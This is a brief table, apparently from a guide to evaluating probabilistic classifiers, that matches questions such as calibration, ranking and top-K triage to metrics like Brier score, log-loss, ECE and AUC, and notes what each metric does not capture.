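| How good are decisions over a plausible range of thresholds? | Brier score or log-loss restricted to that range | thresholds outside the range |
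| Which classifier's probabilities are closer to the truth? | Brier score or log-loss, on the same cases | the cause of the error |
| Do cases given 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time? | Reliability diagram, with the ECE as a summary | whether the classifier tells cases apart |
| Which cases should a team with room for K check first? | Share of positives among the top K | the order within the top K and the size of the probabilities |
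| How well does the classifier rank cases when K is unknown? | AUC | the size of the probabilities |
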